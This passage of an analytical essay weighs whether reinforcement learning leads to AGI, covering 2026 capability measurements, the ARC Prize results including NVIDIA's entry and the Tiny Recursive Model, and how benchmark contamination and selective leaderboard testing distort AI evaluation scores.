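For AGI, the bigger gap is generalization. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also saw gains on an outside mathematics test, and got similarly regular curves when they trained on mathematics and code together. But they leave open how far such gains generalize. A program can check answers in both subjects, which makes them quite different from learning a new job from a colleague's vague complaints.

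### The trillion-dollar contradiction

*Unraveling AI's Trillion-Dollar Contradiction*, which Devansh published in autumn 2025, argues that record deals for computing power coincided with models that may not need it. OpenAI made a deal with Nvidia for $100 billion and 10 gigawatts of capacity, then another with the rival chipmaker AMD for up to 6 gigawatts, which could also give OpenAI as much as a tenth of AMD. Nvidia was also helping to finance xAI. When suppliers fund their own customers, large orders are weaker evidence that anyone needs the chips.

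But if Ord is right, the second half of the contradiction is doubtful. If RL became too expensive, companies would have to get further gains from longer chains of thought, which use more compute per answer. They would need the chips for training if RL kept working. More efficient models may not reduce total compute use either, because people use models more when answers are cheaper.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said that compute was still scarce in August 2026. They discussed more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade and whether the borrowing could cause a sovereign debt crisis. A company can use all its chips and still never earn back what it paid for them, so Devansh's doubts about whether the investment will pay off may last longer than doubts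 about whether the compute is needed.

### What happened in 2026

AI progress sped up in 2026, when one might have expected it to slow if RL were close to its useful limit. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from a previous high of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate. Contamination can inflate scores on the benchmarks behind such an index, but the models also improved at work inside AI companies.

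OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. OpenAI still considers humans "central to AI development."

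OpenAI was measuring its own product, but outside evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, an independent evaluation organization, and found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

These results are evidence against the prediction that RL-trained models would stall. We can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from RL, because companies also change the starting model, the scaffold and the length of the chain of thought, so Ord's forecast of another jump or two could still be right. The results are also compatible with RL adding individual skills without ever producing a general learner. A model that can monitor a training run overnight but usually can't write the code to serve the finished model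 has a strange set of skills for a general intelligence, although human researchers have gaps too.

### One skeptic changes position

Dwarkesh Patel made the argument about separate skills well in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), published the same month as Devansh's essay. AI companies were using RL to teach models specific job skills, such as making PowerPoint slides the way a consultant does. Patel reasoned that the companies would see no need for this if they believed their models would soon learn on the job as people do. He added that an automated AI researcher wouldn't need to know about slides either. He found it "super implausible" that a model without a child's basic ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI.

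Eleven months later, Patel (2026) announced a change of mind on this point in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was progress in verifiable domains, where a program can check the answer, and what this implied for AI research. If models can do that research, they can help create a general learner without being one themselves.

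In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Patel calls it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and assume it can automate all white-collar work. One can therefore accept much of Devansh's criticism of today's models and still expect RL to lead to AGI indirectly. This route requires AI research to be checkable enough for RL to master. Some of that work, such as deciding which research direction deserves the next year's budget, doesn't give the clear result that a short experiment does.

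The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) introduces a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil still expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

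Erdil's forecast fits doubts about RL much better than Patel's does, but it gives little support to Devansh's claim that scaling RL will never lead to AGI. Devansh does not appear to have revised that claim, and the June 2026 press release still favored research into alternatives. If that research succeeds and RL-trained models do much of it, the claim will have been wrong, even though Devansh will have been right that AGI needed something else.

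## What benchmark scores and launch claims show

Much of the evidence for rapid AI progress comes from benchmarks, including those behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it matters whether Devansh is right to distrust them. In December 2025, Devansh held a livestream on NVIDIA's much-publicized ARC-AGI win and DeepSeek's "propaganda problem." Devansh's conclusions about the two subjects aren't clear from the livestream's title, but NVIDIA's win is a good example of how much a true announcement can leave out.

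### What NVIDIA won

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so in theory nobody can prepare for one. In ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in 2025, up to ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it, so an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100 percent.

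NVIDIA announced its victory in a contest on this benchmark under the headline "NVIDIA Kaggle Grandmasters Win Artificial General Intelligence Competition." The winning score was 24.03 percent. *ARC Prize 2025*, the organizers' report (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), confirms that figure on the private test set and puts the runner-up at 16.53 percent. Another version of NVIDIA's announcement gives 27.64 percent. The difference is only about four puzzles on a test of 120, but the organizers' number is the one to use.

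The win was still impressive because the team used a model with only 4 billion weights, which cost $0.20 per puzzle to run. They trained it on large numbers of artificial puzzles, then again on the examples in each new puzzle before it answered. NVIDIA said the model outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. By the end of 2025, however, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31 percent at $0.81 per puzzle. With a scaffold from the company Poetiq that repeatedly checked and revised its answers, it reached 54 percent at $31 per puzzle. The comparison is rough because testing a commercial model on the fully private puzzles would send them to its maker's servers.

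Poetiq's result supports Devansh's view that the software around a model matters, although the extra 23 points came at 38 times the cost. Token use can vary even more on a single puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe one that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a more thorough mode, used 138,000. A launch chart that shows only accuracy leaves out this difference.

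Private puzzles stop a model from memorizing the answers, but Chollet and colleagues still warn of "new forms of benchmark contamination." They think AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on how well training covered the subject. NVIDIA's artificial puzzles show how a team can legitimately prepare for a test whose designers wanted to make preparation impossible. Students prepare the same way with past exam papers, and most learn something, but their marks then partly measure how much they practiced.

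### The 7-million-parameter headline

Devansh's own headlines should be examined in the same way. *How a 7-Million Parameter Model Beats GPT, Gemini, and Claude at Reasoning* is about the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, which won the contest's top prize for a research paper. Parameters here are the same as weights.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes a network with only two layers that improves an answer by going over it repeatedly. It works with the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of working notes z, which are numbers rather than words. Each round has two parts:

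z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z), once

For Sudoku, the network f updates its notes six times and then its answer once. It does this three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps, so it can run 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times on one puzzle. If an early answer has two 7s in the same row, a later round can change one of them and then fix the squares that depended on it. An LLM writes its answer from left to right, so one wrong digit can spoil the whole grid unless the model corrects it.

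TRM learned Sudoku from 1,000 difficult puzzles with their solutions. After every improvement step, the training program compared the current answer with the solution and adjusted the weights. TRM then solved 87.4 percent of a test set of 423,000 other puzzles. An earlier and larger network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had solved 55 percent. The biggest difference was that TRM's training corrected a whole round of the loop instead of only its last two operations. Without that change, TRM scored 56.5 percent.

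Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini all scored zero on the same Sudoku test and on a set of hard mazes, according to *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*. TRM scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 percent but well below the 66.7 percent of xAI's Grok 4. TRM scored 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, for which The Decoder lists 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.0 for o3-mini and 0.7 for Claude 3.7.

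The headline is true of certain models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on certain puzzles. But it names whole families of models, which gain new members every few months. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 31 percent on ARC-AGI-2, nearly four times TRM's score.

The phrase "at reasoning" is harder to defend. TRM had trained on each type of puzzle it faced, while the LLMs were general models that also had to handle tasks like discussing contracts and writing code. The 87.4 percent score on Sudoku came from a version of TRM with 5 million weights. A 7-million-weight version that used attention, the mechanism LLMs use to relate one part of a text to another, scored 74.7 percent. An LLM could also write a short program that solves Sudokus by trial and error, much as some models did for Tower of Hanoi after the Apple puzzle study.

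There is a reasonable case for calling what TRM does reasoning, in a narrow sense. It solved hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar puzzles by revising its answers. If a person did that, we'd say they were reasoning about Sudokus, but we wouldn't conclude that they could reason about a lease. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a follow-up, describes TRM's predecessor more modestly as a solver of hard constraint-satisfaction puzzles, in which the answer has to obey fixed rules. It also cites work showing that TRM can get stuck, depending on where it starts, and that adding random noise helps it escape.

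TRM is an awkward example for somebody who argues that reasoning models compress rather than search. It has no outside program to propose and reject candidates, so its skill lies in its weights and the loop that reuses them. CompressARC, which won third prize for a paper in the same contest, is even more awkward. It starts with 76,000 random weights and trains on a single puzzle to find the shortest description of the examples. It solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without branching search. The score is modest, but compression alone was enough to find rules the network had never seen.

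These models give better support to Devansh's interest in small, efficient designs. The Stack's *Samsung's tiny new recursive model beats monster LLMs* calls TRM slow because its ARC-AGI experiments took about three days on four H100 chips, but that is about 288 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of what Khatri and colleagues used to study RL.

### How leaked questions inflate a score

Many older benchmarks have no private test set, and anybody can find the questions online. If a share c of the questions has leaked, the reported score is

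reported score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

where a is the model's true accuracy and m is its accuracy on the leaked questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70 percent, a fifth of the questions have leaked, and it gets 98 percent of those right. Its reported score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 98 = 75.6 percent.

The gain is c × (m − a), or 5.6 points here. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would gain only 1.6 points from the same leak, because it already answers most of the questions correctly. Contamination therefore tends to narrow the gap between the scores of weak and strong models. It can also reverse their ranking if only one model is contaminated. For example, the 70 percent model above would outscore an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 74 percent.

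Critics worried about contamination in GPT-4's results on coding problems and on the bar exam, where it reportedly reached the 90th percentile. AI as Normal Technology's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* called contamination the smaller problem, because a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions. Devansh uses the story of the doorman to make the same point about jobs in general.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried to measure contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, all old by late-2026 standards.

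For their first experiment, they searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They flagged 13.8 percent, where the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. The rate for philosophy was 66.7 percent, but that was only six of nine questions. A question on the web may also never have entered a model's training data, or may have entered it in another form that the search missed.

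Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 3 to 5.4 points to scores, depending on the category. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4. The estimate therefore rises as a model gets better, even though the true gain should shrink. Their formula would still give a 5.5-point gain for a model that got every question right.

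In their next, more informative experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions and also wrote versions that described the main people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the originals to 56.4 on the reworded questions and 54.5 on the indirect ones, a total drop of 7 points. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with memory, since identifying "the general who lost at Waterloo" adds a step to a question about Napoleon. The breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points for what should be the same data, so at least one of the two calculations is wrong.

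In the last experiment, the researchers tested recall directly by hiding either one of the wrong answers or a long word in the question and asking the model to supply it. On average, they flagged 72.5 percent of questions because the model restored the missing word or got at least half the words of the missing answer. But LLMs learn to predict missing words. Anyone can complete "the French ___ of 1789" without having seen the test, so the success rate the researchers assumed for a model with no prior exposure, almost zero, is far too low. They would have needed a comparison with new, unpublished questions.

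DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2 percent on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options. It never restored a hidden word exactly, though the other models did so at least half the time, but it had the highest rate of partial matches for the missing answers. Reddy M and Karmakar explain this as "distributed memorization," in which the model remembers the ideas without the wording. It seems more likely that their program mistook R1's long chain of thought for its answer. A text that long would contain half the words of many possible answers without matching any exactly.

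They also claim that all three experiments rank the subject categories in the same order, with science and mathematics the most contaminated, but their own figures contradict this. Indirect wording lowered scores by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but by an average of only 9 points in the three science and mathematics subjects. The study gives good reason to distrust high MMLU scores, but it does not reliably show how much contamination inflates them.

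### Launches and leaderboards

A company can inflate its score even if no test questions leak. On Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Willison called this practice a classic example of gaming a leaderboard, and pointed to a paper that identified 27 private versions Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

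Luck alone can make the best score among many versions much too high. If 27 versions are equally good, but chance moves their scores up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Trying 27 versions is sensible product development, but a company should test the chosen one again and publish the new score.

OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics, and could see many of its problems before announcing results for its model o3. An account of a 2025 conference talk by AI Engineer corrects the speaker, Emrani, who had said OpenAI had access to the whole dataset. Epoch had said that OpenAI would not receive the solutions to a separate set of problems, and OpenAI had reportedly agreed not to train on the data. Access doesn't prove contamination, but a company that can study the questions and announce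 its own score before an independent test has an advantage over its rivals, even if it keeps its promises.

OpenAI's models have since produced new mathematics, so doubts about that early score now have little bearing on what its models can do. They are still a good reason to ask who ran the test, or who is making the claim when there was no test. Fortune (2025) described reports that OpenAI staff were telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. At about the same time, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, complained that "twitter hype is out of control again."

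Devansh's publicity has a similar weakness. The June 2026 press release on ACCESS Newswire credits Devansh's work at ICICI Bank with about 95 percent accuracy at identifying customers and predicting which would take up an offer. Like the Parkinson's figure, this one means little without the share of customers who took up an offer.

### Rankings can survive bad scores

The best defense of benchmarks is that people mostly use them to choose between models, and an inflated score can still help with that. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* found a small mistake in the comparison with GPT-4 that Anthropic published when it launched Claude 3. But its author, who had used the models, agreed that Claude 3 was slightly better. The article describes some other announcements as far more misleading, such as Google's claim that PaLM beat all publicly available models on many language tasks.

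Reddy M and Karmakar's figures support this defense, although they don't use them that way. These are the six models' scores on the original questions and on the indirect versions:

| Model | Original questions | Indirect versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 49.0% |
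| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 26.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but Qwen's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 24.5 points to 9.4. Substantial contamination can therefore leave a ranking unchanged while distorting the gaps between models. On the questions that were only reworded, GPT-4o rises from fourth place to second, but it had written those questions itself. R1's last place probably reflects the scoring fault.

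Rankings also depend on the test. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 led on ARC-AGI-2 and several practical benchmarks but trailed Gemini 3 Pro on two indexes that combine many tests (Dickson, 2025). This disagreement is useful to a buyer, so Dickson goes too far in thinking that the race between AI companies has taken away most of the benchmarks' value. A law firm choosing a model to compare contracts should care more about a test on its own contracts than about either ranking.

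A good average can also hide unreliable behavior. If a model always failed the same 3 percent of questions, users could learn to avoid them. But a model that is right 97 percent of the time and makes random errors has only an 86 percent chance of being right five times in a row. This supports Devansh's complaint about commentators who publish after trying a new model once or twice, and the advice to repeat a résumé evaluation five to fifteen times.
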